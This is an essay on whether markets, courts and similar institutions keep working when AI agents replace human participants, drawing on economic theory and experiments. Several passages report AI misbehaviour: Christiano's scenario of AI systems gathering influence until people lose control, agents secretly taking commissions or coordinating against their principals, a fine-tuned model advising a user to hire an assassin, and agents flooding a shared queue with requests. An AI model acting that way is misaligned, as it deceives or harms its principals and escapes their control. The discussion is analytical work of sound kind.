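# Can existing institutions work with AI participants? Institutional robustness and the replacement of people by AI agents

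## Institutions, their participants and what it means for one to break

An institution is a set of rules, with some means of enforcing them, that governs how people deal with one another. Street markets, online auctions, small-claims courts, elections and scientific peer review are all institutions in this sense. Many economists hold that well-designed institutions give acceptable results even when the people in them are selfish, careless or poorly informed. Their evidence comes almost entirely from institutions with human participants. AI agents have begun to search, bargain, apply and pay where only people used to, and it is still unclear how much of the economists' view applies to them.

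Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that humans built the legal and commercial arrangements behind modern markets for other humans. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) makes the same observation about economic infrastructure more broadly. This is a reason to doubt that these arrangements will work with AI participants, but it doesn't show that they will fail, and Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, treats the question as one for experiment. The answer probably varies by institution, because institutions depend on different conditions. An auction works best when bidders know what the object is worth to them, a court needs defendants who have something to lose, and a public consultation benefits from the effort it takes to write in.

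A student wants to buy a used bicycle for less than 300 euros on a resale website. The website's rules on listings, payment and refunds make up the institution. The student and the sellers are its participants, the people who make the decisions that the rules govern. In other institutions, a participant might be a bidder, an applicant, a litigant, a voter or an official. The student gives the job to an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending offers or payments, without needing approval for each one. Most present agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text. The agent compares listings, haggles with sellers and pays. The student is now its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and who bears the gains and losses. Instructions can be much less specific than the student's. Hadfield and Koh cite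 a proposed test in which an agent receives $100,000 and is told to turn it into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months.

In everyday speech, a bank or a university is also an "institution". In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) reserved the word for the rules of the game and classed organisations as artificial players. The distinction is useful here because a bank that replaces its loan officers with software changes a participant in the credit market but may leave the market's rules unchanged.

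### Circumstances, rules and behaviour

Hurwicz and Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, supplied the framework that makes such a change easy to analyse. In it, an institution's results depend on three things. The first is the participants' circumstances, meaning what they want, own and know, and what they can produce and at what cost. The second is the rules, which determine the messages a participant may send (a bid, a vote, a claim for damages) and what follows from each combination of messages. The third is behaviour, meaning the messages participants actually send, given their circumstances and the rules. Smith (2002), in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, calls the three environment, institution and behaviour, following a scheme he published in 1982.

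In symbols, let *e*ᵢ stand for the circumstances of participant *i* and *R* for the rules. The participant sends a message

*m*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *R*),

where *b*ᵢ is that participant's way of behaving, and the rules turn everybody's messages into an outcome:

outcome = *g*(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ).

The function *g* is part of the rules *R*. Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007) quotes the Nobel committee's summary, which compares *g* to a machine that processes the messages it receives, whether the private information in them is true or false. A legislature or a website owner can rewrite *g* directly, but it can change human participants' *b* only indirectly, through their incentives. When the participants are AI agents, a developer can also change *b* directly by retraining them, and a user can do so by giving them different instructions.

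The Independent Institute, an American think tank, illustrates the design of such rules with two children sharing a pie. One child cuts and the other chooses. The chooser will take the larger piece, so the cutter cuts as evenly as possible. Suppose the chooser is replaced by a cousin who likes pie just as much but always takes the nearer piece, out of habit or good manners. The rule and the appetites are the same, but a cutter who knows the cousin's habit can cut one large piece and one small piece, turn the small one towards the cousin, and keep the large one. The fair division depended on a chooser who compares the pieces and takes the larger one. Replacing the chooser also changes how the cutter behaves.

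Economists often describe a stable state of an institution as a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own conduct. Hurwicz argued that such a state still needs enforcement, although some have argued that it enforces itself. Participants in the equilibrium cannot gain by switching to another move that the rules allow, but they may gain from an illegal one, so somebody has to make illegal moves less attractive. Whether anybody can do so depends partly on the composition of the society and on what its members value. Hurwicz's example of a failure was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never managed to enforce effectively.

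Replacing a person with an AI agent can expand what a participant is able to do. When buyers were people, none of them could open ten thousand negotiations overnight on a resale website. Websites did not need a rule against it, so an agent that does this may not be breaking any rule.

### Adviser, representative, independent participant

"Replacing people with AI" covers at least three arrangements, and the same institution can respond differently to each.

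| Arrangement | The bicycle case | Who decides | Who bears the gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | The system suggests an offer of 240 euros and the student sends it, changes it or ignores it | The student | The student |
| AI representative | The agent makes the offer, haggles and pays from the student's account | The agent | The student |
| Independent AI participant | An agent with its own account buys the bicycle in order to rent it out | The agent | The agent, so far as the law lets it own anything |

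When an AI only advises, a human still decides what to do. That person may be better informed than before, but can still feel embarrassed, run out of time or fear a lawsuit. An AI representative replaces the human's behaviour, but the circumstances remain largely those of the principal. For example, an agent buying a bicycle for a student works within the student's budget and acts on the student's wish for a bicycle. However, the agent may pursue something other than what the principal wants. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to writing a contract, since nobody can specify in advance the preferred choice in every situation. An independent AI participant changes the circumstances as well, because it has its own wants and makes offers from its own means rather than a human's budget.

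Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared advising people with representing them, using the same AI model for both. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips whose value to each player was private. Every group played three games: one in which players could consult an adviser that proposed moves, one in which a coach commented on moves they had drafted, and one in which they could let a delegate move for them, without being able to veto its moves. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups without AI had captured about 54% of the available gains. Access to the adviser raised that share by 0.6 percentage points and access to the coach by 2.6, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Access to the delegate raised it by 8.4 points (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons). Even so, 44% of the players said they would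 pick the adviser for another game, against 19% for the delegate.

The statistical support is thin, and the setting may have favoured the delegate because the model needed over ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left people little time to weigh advice. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to people editing or ignoring good suggestions and drifting back to cautious, even-looking swaps. Accepted offers made with AI help created almost the same joint gain in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). The difference was larger for offers that people made unaided, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. As with the pie, the human participants seem to have changed their behaviour too.

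Independent AI participants are a more unusual case. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources, temporarily supported one another and negotiated access to opportunities. Outside the laboratory, such agents would need a lot of infrastructure to do things that institutions assume people can already do. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) lists ways to establish an agent's identity, payment networks that run at machine speed, and ways for agents to find available services.

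The line between representative and independent participant isn't always sharp. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, from a "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues think that even representatives need more than a thin identity, because principals will often fail to control their agents and the law must therefore also be able to aim incentives at the agents themselves. They propose a company that humans own and AI systems run. Such a company falls somewhere between the two lower rows of the table, since its owners keep a stake while the agents make the decisions and manage property in the company's name.

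### Four results of a substitution

Robustness is an institution's ability to keep producing acceptable results when its participants or circumstances change. It comes in degrees, and such a change can have four outcomes worth distinguishing. For example, a popular restaurant might take free bookings by message and keep one table each evening for whoever gives the best reason for needing it, such as an anniversary or a farewell dinner. Its guests then begin to book through AI representatives.

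The booking system may simply work as before. The tables fill, and they fill with people who want to eat there.

An institution may also keep working while its gains go to different people. A restaurant, for example, may be as full as ever, but with guests who have fast AI agents taking the Saturday evening tables and leaving Tuesday for everyone else. An owner who counted only occupied tables would miss this change.

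In other cases the system works after a change, such as a fee, a cap or an identity check. Suppose agents each reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute. A deposit stops this, and the booking system still does the same job in much the same way.

Finally, an institution can fail because a condition it relied on no longer holds. The custom of the last table worked because few people would bother to invent a touching story. Once every request comes with one, the owner can't tell which guest has the best reason. Selling the table to the highest bidder would fill it, but would abandon the custom's purpose of giving it to that guest. An amendment keeps an institution's purpose, whereas a replacement serves a different purpose or needs quite different rules. Real cases will sometimes fall in between.

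*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one such case. In an experiment, agents managed job queues on a computer system with limited capacity. Lacking any other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The queue failed under its existing rules, but a cap on requests per agent might have saved it. If so, it belongs with the institutions that need an amendment. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice, and adds that this would depend on how willing they are to cooperate.

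To place a case on this scale, we first have to state what counts as success. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people often conflate when they say that a set of rules "works". The rules are coherent if their parts fit together, implementable if participants with given capacities can carry them out, and viable if the resulting behaviour meets a stated criterion. A restaurant owner and a disappointed guest may judge the same bookings by different criteria, so they can disagree about whether the booking rules are viable and both be right.

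The performance of AI agents should also be compared with what people achieved under the same rules. Human groups in the chip game missed almost half of the possible gains, so an AI substitute that does the same has not broken the institution. The arrival of AI agents does not by itself justify new rules either. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues for redesigning financial markets around mixed populations of people and agents, and reports a simulation in which the same agents gained or lost depending on the rule. Yet it accepts that existing rules should stay wherever tested and certified agents do well enough under them.

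### How AI agents differ from people

Six differences recur in this literature and bear on what institutions rely on.

- Copying is cheap: whoever can run one agent can usually run a thousand, or swap one for another.
- Agents are fast, and can read, answer and act at a pace that no human counterpart or supervisor can match.
- Each further action costs little, whether it is an offer, an application or a complaint.
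- Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so that they may all make the same mistake at the same moment.
- An agent has no body to imprison and, unless the law allows it property, no wealth to lose.
- Training and instruction set what an agent pursues, often imprecisely, where a person's wants come from needs, family and experience.

Gurney and Morstatter point out that copying an agent's skill doesn't end scarcity, because computing power, time and access can remain scarce. How these traits affect an institution also depends on its rules. When agents can be copied, even the number of participants depends on how the rules count copies, which is one reason copying complicates liability.

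Gurney and Morstatter show this with a simulation in which sixteen suppliers of route planning, each copied once, serve eight customers who post 64 tasks. The market has 40 participants under rules that admit every copy as a new supplier. It has 24 under rules that treat a copy as capacity its original owner licenses out, and temporary helpers without accounts do the work. It has 40 again under a third set of rules, which makes each copy a successor that shares its original's duties but inherits none of its money. Under all three sets, the agents complete the same 64 tasks by the same routes and in the same time; only ownership, duty and payment differ. No task failed in these runs, so they did not test how the shared duties would work after a failure.

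## Why economists expect good rules to work with imperfect people

The idea that rules can make up for the faults of the people under them is older than economics as a profession. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay from the early 1740s, David Hume endorsed political writers' maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no aim except private interest. Hume didn't believe that most people are knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained that people care what others think of them, but a politician who serves a party wins its approval whatever outsiders say, so shame restrains him less. He added that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways the majority, the whole assembly acts as though every member were selfish.

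Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, provided they have understanding. Each devil wants laws that protect him and would secretly like to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets these wishes against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Kant's proviso is demanding because the devils, however wicked they are, must be able to see that they would lose more from punishment than they would gain from theft.

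In his 1945 lecture *Individualism: True and False*, Friedrich Hayek praised Adam Smith and his contemporaries for seeking a system that makes use of people "in all their given variety and complexity", including the bad and the stupid. He thought the chief merit of such a system is that bad people can do the least harm in it. It can also work when people are ignorant, because nobody has to understand the whole. A baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it, even without knowing that the harvest failed.

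In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a reason for designers to assume the worst of people, even though people vary. They accepted that many officials are public-spirited, but argued that harm tends to grow faster than misconduct. Suppose half of a country's tax officials never overcharge, the other half overcharge by 10%, and the damage rises with the square of the overcharge. The average overcharge is 5%, which would do 25 units of damage. But the average damage is 50 units, because half the officials do none and the other half do 100 units each. A designer who planned for the average official would expect half the harm that occurs. Brennan and Buchanan added that a few self-seekers can push others into behaving the same way, since people who show restraint are at a disadvantage when their rivals show none.

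Later writers turned this idea into a test. Peter Leeson and Robert Subrick, in *Robust Political Economy* (2006), call an arrangement robust if it still serves people well when ideal assumptions about their motives and information fail. Mark Pennington's 2011 book of the same name applies the test to markets, welfare and environmental policy. He concludes that private property and limited government do better on it than the alternatives, partly because people can leave arrangements that serve them badly. Others could accept the test but dispute his conclusion. The test is hard to apply to AI because it varies what participants want and know but assumes they are otherwise human. These writers did not have in mind a participant that can make a thousand copies of itself overnight.

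### A buyer who chooses at random

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) dropped even the assumption that participants are trying to achieve something. It derived the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises, from buyers who choose at random. Economists had usually explained the law by assuming that buyers choose sensibly.

Take a buyer with an income of 100, who spends all of it on two goods and picks at random how to divide the money. Let *α* be the share that goes to one of the goods, *I* the income and *p* the price of that good. The buyer then gets

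*x* = *αI* / *p*

units of it. If every division of the money is equally likely, *α* is ½ on average. At a price of 5 the buyer takes ½ × 100 / 5 = 10 units on average, and at a price of 10 only ½ × 100 / 10 = 5. In a single week the buyer might take any amount from 0 to 20 at the lower price, and from 0 to 10 at the higher one. Over many buyers these accidents cancel out, and demand halves when the price doubles.

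The divisions need not be equally likely. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) showed that the result holds for any probability distribution whose average share is strictly between 0 and 1. A buyer who spends an average of 30% of income on the good buys an average of 6 units at a price of 5 and 3 at a price of 10. But the proof assumes that the distribution stays the same when the price changes. If the average share rose from 30% to 80% when the price doubled, average purchases would rise from 6 units to 8. A person who takes a high price as a sign of quality might buy this way, and so might an AI agent that a seller has learned to steer.

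Becker also considered buyers who keep buying whatever they bought before. Someone used to buying 16 units at a price of 5 spends 80. If the price rises to 10, the same 16 units would cost 160, more than the budget allows, so this buyer has to buy less. Someone used to buying 4 units can keep doing so by spending less on other things. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (2013) that the budget forces some habitual buyers to adjust but not others, which is enough to reduce total demand.

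The argument about sellers is different. Alchian (1950) had already dropped the assumption that firms maximise profit. His firms get by on imitation and trial and error, and survive if they make any profit at all. Becker argued similarly that a higher price lets more firms and production methods cover their costs, while a lower price drives some out, whatever their owners intended. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, finds this argument less tidy than the one about buyers, but draws the general lesson that the results come from constraints, because buyers can't spend more than they have and firms can't lose money for ever.

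Although Becker wanted to defend standard economics, he concluded that the evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational would equally justify treating them "as if" they were irrational (quoted in Murray 2024, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*). A downward-sloping demand curve doesn't show that buyers get what they want, because someone who buys at random may buy 10 units of a good they dislike. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer therefore argue that orderly markets need not be optimal, and Shalizi makes much the same point about welfare economics. AI representatives could likewise produce a regular demand curve while buying things that the people they represent don't want.

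The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different problem, which Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. Becker's buyers respond to prices but take them as given, and Kirzner thought that somebody must be setting those prices on purpose. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reply that random traders in a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post asks, can move prices towards the expected level if they are not allowed to trade at a loss. In that setting, at least, the trading rules seem to do much of the price adjustment that Kirzner thought required purposeful traders.

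Marcus Shera, writing for the website Econlib, argues that anyone who extends economics beyond markets needs more tools than the budget constraint. Running out of money removes options, but a fine for littering leaves the option open at a cost, so a person who litters at random will litter as much as before. Kant's devils would stop because they look ahead. Similarly, a spending cap on the account works even if an AI agent understands nothing, but the threat of a lawsuit works only if the agent, or someone in control of it, considers the threat.

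### Hanson's extension to AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has applied this tradition to AI since at least 2009. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they like, work that pays, cheap goods and safety from theft and violence, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots (which for him include AI systems) the same way. While machines and people have similar abilities, people should want capable, law-abiding machines as trading partners. Once machines are far more capable, people will resemble pensioners abroad, who have little to sell and depend on others to respect their savings.

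Hanson says this comfortable retirement depends on the machines using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with people. If they do, robbing retired humans weakens rules that the machines need for their own dealings. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disputes that the machines would use the same law for both. It argues that humans have long had property law without extending it to dodos, and until recently often denied its protection to humans from other cultures. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* says that, at first glance, a powerful being gains by seizing property whenever the property's value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds what the owner would have produced with it. The essay's author nevertheless came to take Hanson's view more seriously than before.

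In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose creating the conditions for such trade deliberately, by allowing AI systems to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages. Many small, repeated deals would then give both sides something to lose from a conflict, though they warn that this would not solve every problem. Their proposal and most of Hanson's argument are about independent AI participants. Indifference to values is much harder to defend for AI representatives, because an agent that obeys every law but buys the student the wrong bicycle has failed.

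Hanson discussed representation in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, and some accumulate influence until people lose control. Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains that agents can keep because their principals can't see everything the agents know and do. For example, a purchasing agent that secretly takes a commission from a seller earns an agency rent.

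Economists have studied the losses from delegation at length. According to Hanson, they found that delegation gets harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, an agent is hard to replace or agents can easily coordinate. They did not find that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs people to run the estate. Hanson doubts that the child does worse as the available managers become more capable. He argues that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to show why.

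His list has mixed implications for AI. Copying makes an agent easy to replace, which should reduce its rents, but copies of one model may also coordinate more easily against their principals.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents could make AI systems rich, and the harm would come later, if they used their wealth to shape the future or to fight people over resources. Economists' measure of the cost of delegation leaves out this kind of harm, just as it leaves out the damage done by an employee who saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer. Models of that cost therefore can't settle how likely the harm is.

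Carlier and Davidson also considered the older fear that a very capable system will pursue a simple goal in a disastrous way that nobody foresaw. Almost all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it's easy to write a model without this assumption. For example, a principal might reward an agent for lowering carbon dioxide levels, unaware that a certain chemical reaction would lower them and kill everyone. The principal would then be rewarding the agent for causing that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists give this case little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately.

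Two of their other points apply to ordinary institutions. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, although this could be the normal situation for someone who hires an AI representative. Most models also assume courts will enforce contracts, an assumption that might not hold for powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson thought people would stop using AI agents if contracts with them proved unenforceable. A commenter replied that people might well continue if the losses stayed small compared with the benefits.

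Hanson replied in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, only said where the burden of argument lies. He dismissed the complaint that the models are fragile and rest on assumptions, because critics could say that of any theory. He is right about the general complaint, but economists have hardly modelled weak principals, such as the twelve-year-old monarch, and that is a specific gap. We can learn little about such principals from a model in which the principal understands everything. The existing work therefore neither establishes the risk nor rules it out, as Carlier and Davidson say. They think new models could still show how large the rents of AI agents would be.

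### Rules for knaves can make people worse

People may notice that a rule treats them as knaves, a drawback of Hume's maxim that he didn't discuss. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for a delay of more than ten minutes. Lateness rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, the parents kept arriving late.

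The economist Samuel Bowles uses this case against Hume in *The Moral Economy* (2016). The fine turned lateness from an imposition on a teacher into a cheap way to buy extra childcare. Bowles describes a similar result in Boston, where the fire commissioner replaced unlimited sick leave with a fifteen-day limit and docked the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. The number who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. On this view, a designer can't take people's motives as given when choosing rules, because the rules change the motives. In the earlier notation, a change in the rules *R* also changes the circumstances *e*.

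Defenders of the maxim can reply that the Haifa fine was too small, and that a fine of 200 shekels would have made parents arrive on time. That may be true, but it would also have punished parents delayed by an accident. A better reply is that Hume was writing about checks on political power, where trusting the wrong person does far more harm than offending an honest one. Bowles accepts that incentives can work. He points to Ireland, where a small tax on plastic bags, introduced in 2002, cut their use by more than 90% within weeks. A public campaign had presented the tax as a way to protect the countryside, so paying it felt like littering rather than buying something. The effect of an incentive seems to depend on what people take it to mean as well as on its size.

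AI agents complicate this trade-off. An AI agent acting for a parent might feel no guilt about lateness, and so weigh the 10-shekel fine against another half-hour of work from the first day. If every parent used such an agent, a rule for knaves would do no moral damage. But people and agents will often share an institution. The restaurant's deposit, aimed at agents that overbook, will also apply to guests who always turned up out of courtesy, and some of them may conclude that paying it entitles them to stay at home.

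### Why relabelling people as AI is not enough

Hadfield and Koh argue against simply replacing the people in economic models with AI agents and leaving the rest unchanged, even if the theory works for knaves, devils and random buyers. They do see why the substitution is attractive. Developers build AI systems to optimise, much as economists assume people do, and several experiments found that LLMs choose roughly as expected-utility theory predicts, as if they weighed the value of each outcome by its probability. Where LLMs depart from the theory, they may show biases like those of people. Hadfield and Koh give four reasons for rejecting the substitution.

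Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have stable preferences, and have hardly studied whether the models hold stable beliefs or revise them sensibly when new data arrive. Some results have been poor. The best model in a 2024 test of strategic reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing, and in a later study almost all models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit.

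Their next reason is that AI is advancing so quickly that findings about one generation of models can be useless for the next. Those test scores illustrate how quickly a description of AI behaviour goes out of date, and they are no guide to what current agents can do. Hadfield and Koh therefore concentrate on differences between people and AI that don't depend on the details of a particular model.

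The third reason is that small differences in behaviour can grow when many participants respond to one another. Hadfield and Koh describe elsewhere an extreme model of this by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce goods for people or copies of themselves. Each transaction looks ordinary, but if buyers can't perfectly distinguish a well-functioning machine from one that multiplies slightly too fast, the fast multipliers take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero.

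Finally, nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, because training can have effects that its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. An economist can predict how an agent with a known goal will respond to a price, but the prediction is much less useful if the agent might have a different goal outside the test.

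Becker's defenders can reply that what agents optimise doesn't matter, because demand falls with price even when buyers optimise nothing. This reply works under conditions that Hadfield and Koh set out. AI shoppers' mistakes leave prices in line with what people want if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Becker's argument also needs independence, so that buyers' random choices cancel out. With a thousand independent random buyers, average purchases at a price of 5 will almost always lie between 9.5 and 10.5 units. If all thousand use copies of one model, which make the same random choice each week, the average could be anything from 0 to 20. If the price then doubles and the copies choose afresh, a seller has a one-in-four chance of seeing total purchases rise, contrary to the law of demand, even though every buyer is still within budget and expected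 demand still halves.

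## How the same rules perform with different people and in different circumstances

If a result comes from the constraints people face rather than from their character, it should stay much the same when very different people follow the same rules. Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir tested this in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991). Players in each city played one of two games for money over ten rounds.

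In the market game, one seller had an object worth nothing to the seller and 1,000 tokens to each of nine buyers. Every buyer made an offer, and the seller could accept or refuse the highest. In all four cities the price rose to 1,000 tokens or just below, so the seller got almost all of the gain.

The other game was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. If players cared only about money, the second would accept 5 tokens out of 1,000, and the first would offer no more. Actual offers were far higher and differed by city. In the last round, the most common offer was still 500 tokens in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 400 or 450 in Tokyo and 400 in Jerusalem. Players in Jerusalem did not refuse more often, even though offers there were lower. Roth and his co-authors concluded that the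 cities differed in what people thought was a reasonable offer, rather than in how hard they bargained.

Buyers in the market game may have had the same ideas about fairness, but they couldn't act on them. A buyer who offers an even 500 loses the object to anyone who offers 505. Two buyers who prefer a small gain to nothing are enough to push the price almost to the top, even if the other seven would like to share equally. In the ultimatum game, a single person who resents a low offer can reject it and leave both players with nothing. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) reports the same contrast across many laboratory experiments. Competitive markets usually reached the predicted outcome within a few periods, even when that outcome gave one side everything.

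### Students, collectors and children

A much larger sample than the four cities comes from MobLab, an online platform that economics instructors use to run standard experiments in class. Between 2013 and 2017, it recorded about 9,000 observations of double auctions and 10,500 of the ultimatum game, from ten countries and regions. In the most common auction, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and theory predicted 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114. Across all the auctions, prices began on average 15.3% above the predicted level and ended 1.7% above it.

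Both games used the same software everywhere, so we can check which results depended on the region. The table gives *I*², the share of the variation between regional averages that exceeds what sampling error would produce. Statisticians usually treat an *I*² of 25% as low and 75% as high.

| Result | Variation beyond sampling error |
|---|---|
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 86.6% |
| Acceptance of offers | 43.0% |
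| Acceptance, allowing for the size of the offer | 30.6% |
| First price in the double auction | 27.3% |
| Last price in the double auction | 18.2% |

Offers in the ultimatum game clearly differed between regions, while closing prices in the auction hardly did. The figures for acceptance are too imprecise to support firm conclusions, since either could be zero. All the Spanish students who played the ultimatum game were taking game theory, which seems to be associated with low offers, but differences between regions remained after the analysts separated those classes from the rest.

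Prices were similar, but the markets did not work equally well. Students captured 81.5% of the possible gains from trade on average, but the figure ranged from 72.7% in England to 86.0% in Spain, and was only 69.5% in American community colleges. Some of these groups were small, and few instructors offered students money for good decisions. Nearly all the participants were young adults in rich or fast-growing economies. The auctions are good evidence that prices stay roughly the same across countries, but weaker evidence that the gains from trade do.

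Outside the classroom, the economist John List ran experimental markets at collectors' shows, where traders bargained face to face over sports cards and collectors' pins without a central list of bids and asks. Prices again tended towards the predicted level after a few periods. These traders dealt with each other for a living or as a hobby, so their skill might explain the result. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, therefore looked for buyers with as little skill as possible, and found them among children at a shopping mall.

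The experiment first tested whether the children, aged 6 to 18, chose consistently. Each child received eleven sheets showing different combinations of juice boxes and bags of crisps, and picked a favourite from each sheet. Suppose a girl takes two juices and two bags when she could have had three juices and one bag. On another sheet she takes three juices and one bag, although two juices and three bags are on offer. These choices contradict each other, because she first chose two juices and two bags over three juices and one bag, then turned down the same two juices and two bags with an extra bag added. More than half of the tests contained at least one such contradiction.

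List and Millimet then set up bargaining markets in which every buyer was a child who had failed the test. Prices still came close to the prediction after a few rounds, and the market was efficient. But the sellers took the larger part of the gains when the buyers were inexperienced, inconsistent children, whereas experienced and consistent children shared the gains with the sellers more evenly. Someone who looked only at prices and total gains would have called the market robust and missed this difference in how the gains were divided.

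The study also suggests that trading makes people more consistent. List and Millimet gave some children, selected by the hour they arrived, about $25 worth of sports cards and encouraged them to trade. Seven months later, the children who had traded made about two fewer contradictory choices than before, while children who had received no cards and stayed out of the market had barely changed (p = 0.08). Most of the improvement came from those who kept trading regularly. The evidence is fragile, because only 104 of the original 277 children came back and the regular traders had chosen to continue. If the effect is real, though, human markets are robust partly because people lose money and learn from it. An AI agent may not learn this way unless somebody gives it a record of its past trades or retrains it.

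### A camp economy under changing supplies

Experiments usually change the people and hold the circumstances steady. In one prisoner-of-war camp, the circumstances changed while the people stayed largely the same. Radford (1945), a British officer held by the German army during the Second World War, described the camp's economy in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*. Prisoners produced almost nothing. They received roughly equal shares of German rations and Red Cross parcels of food and cigarettes, and traded because their tastes differed. A non-smoker, for example, could swap cigarettes for chocolate.

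Prisoners soon moved from barter to prices in cigarettes, which were uniform, fairly durable and useful for both small and large purchases. They exploited this money in familiar ways. Some rolled cigarettes between their fingers to remove a little tobacco, then spent them at full value. Buyers also paid with the unpopular brands and smoked the good ones, as people once spent worn coins and kept the heavy ones.

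Relative prices changed with supply and need. Oatmeal was expensive while it was rare and became cheap when parcels regularly contained it. In hot weather, the price of cocoa fell and the price of soap rose. Food prices went up when new prisoners arrived, because they were usually hungrier than the rest. Heavy air raids lowered food prices, probably because anxious men smoked more of the cigarettes that served as currency and had fewer left to spend.

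In August 1944 the supplies of parcels and of cigarettes, which served as money, both fell by half. Although food and money had become scarcer in the same proportion, food became slightly cheaper, because smokers were less willing to cut down on cigarettes than prisoners were to cut down on food. Cigarettes ran out early in 1945, parcels ran out soon afterwards, and prices collapsed. Outside the camps, supplies were beginning to recover. The Prisoner of War (1945), a magazine for prisoners' families, reported in February that the full issue of a parcel a week could resume once the camps had enough stock.

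Many prisoners disliked middlemen and believed that each item had a just price, and the camp's leaders backed a scale of recommended prices. The scale worked while the general price level was steady. Once cigarettes became scarce, goods at the recommended prices went unsold and prisoners traded at lower prices. Scarcity outweighed a shared norm of fairness, much as it did among the nine buyers.

Radford thought the camp resembled the outside world because people in both had similar needs, rather than because the prisoners were imitating what they knew. That is hard to establish from his case, because every prisoner had grown up with money and shops. The camp is better evidence that trade can adapt to sharp changes in supply than that it would arise among people who had never seen it. Trade also depended on order, since market prices are of little use to a prisoner if a stronger man can take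 his cigarettes. In Lamsdorf, another German camp, a gang with razors intimidated the prisoners' own officials until the other prisoners took strenuous action against it.

### Small societies and borrowed laws

The people in these examples all lived in societies with money, schools and large markets. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, pointed out that experiments with university students can't show whether a pattern holds for humans in general or only for the narrow range of cultures the students come from. Field researchers therefore ran the ultimatum game and similar games in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries, including societies of foragers, nomadic herders and small farmers.

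Behaviour varied far more than it had among students. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the sum to well over half. The Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, made low offers and almost never refused one. The Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia and divide each catch by elaborate rules, offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift can be unwise because it creates an obligation to repay.

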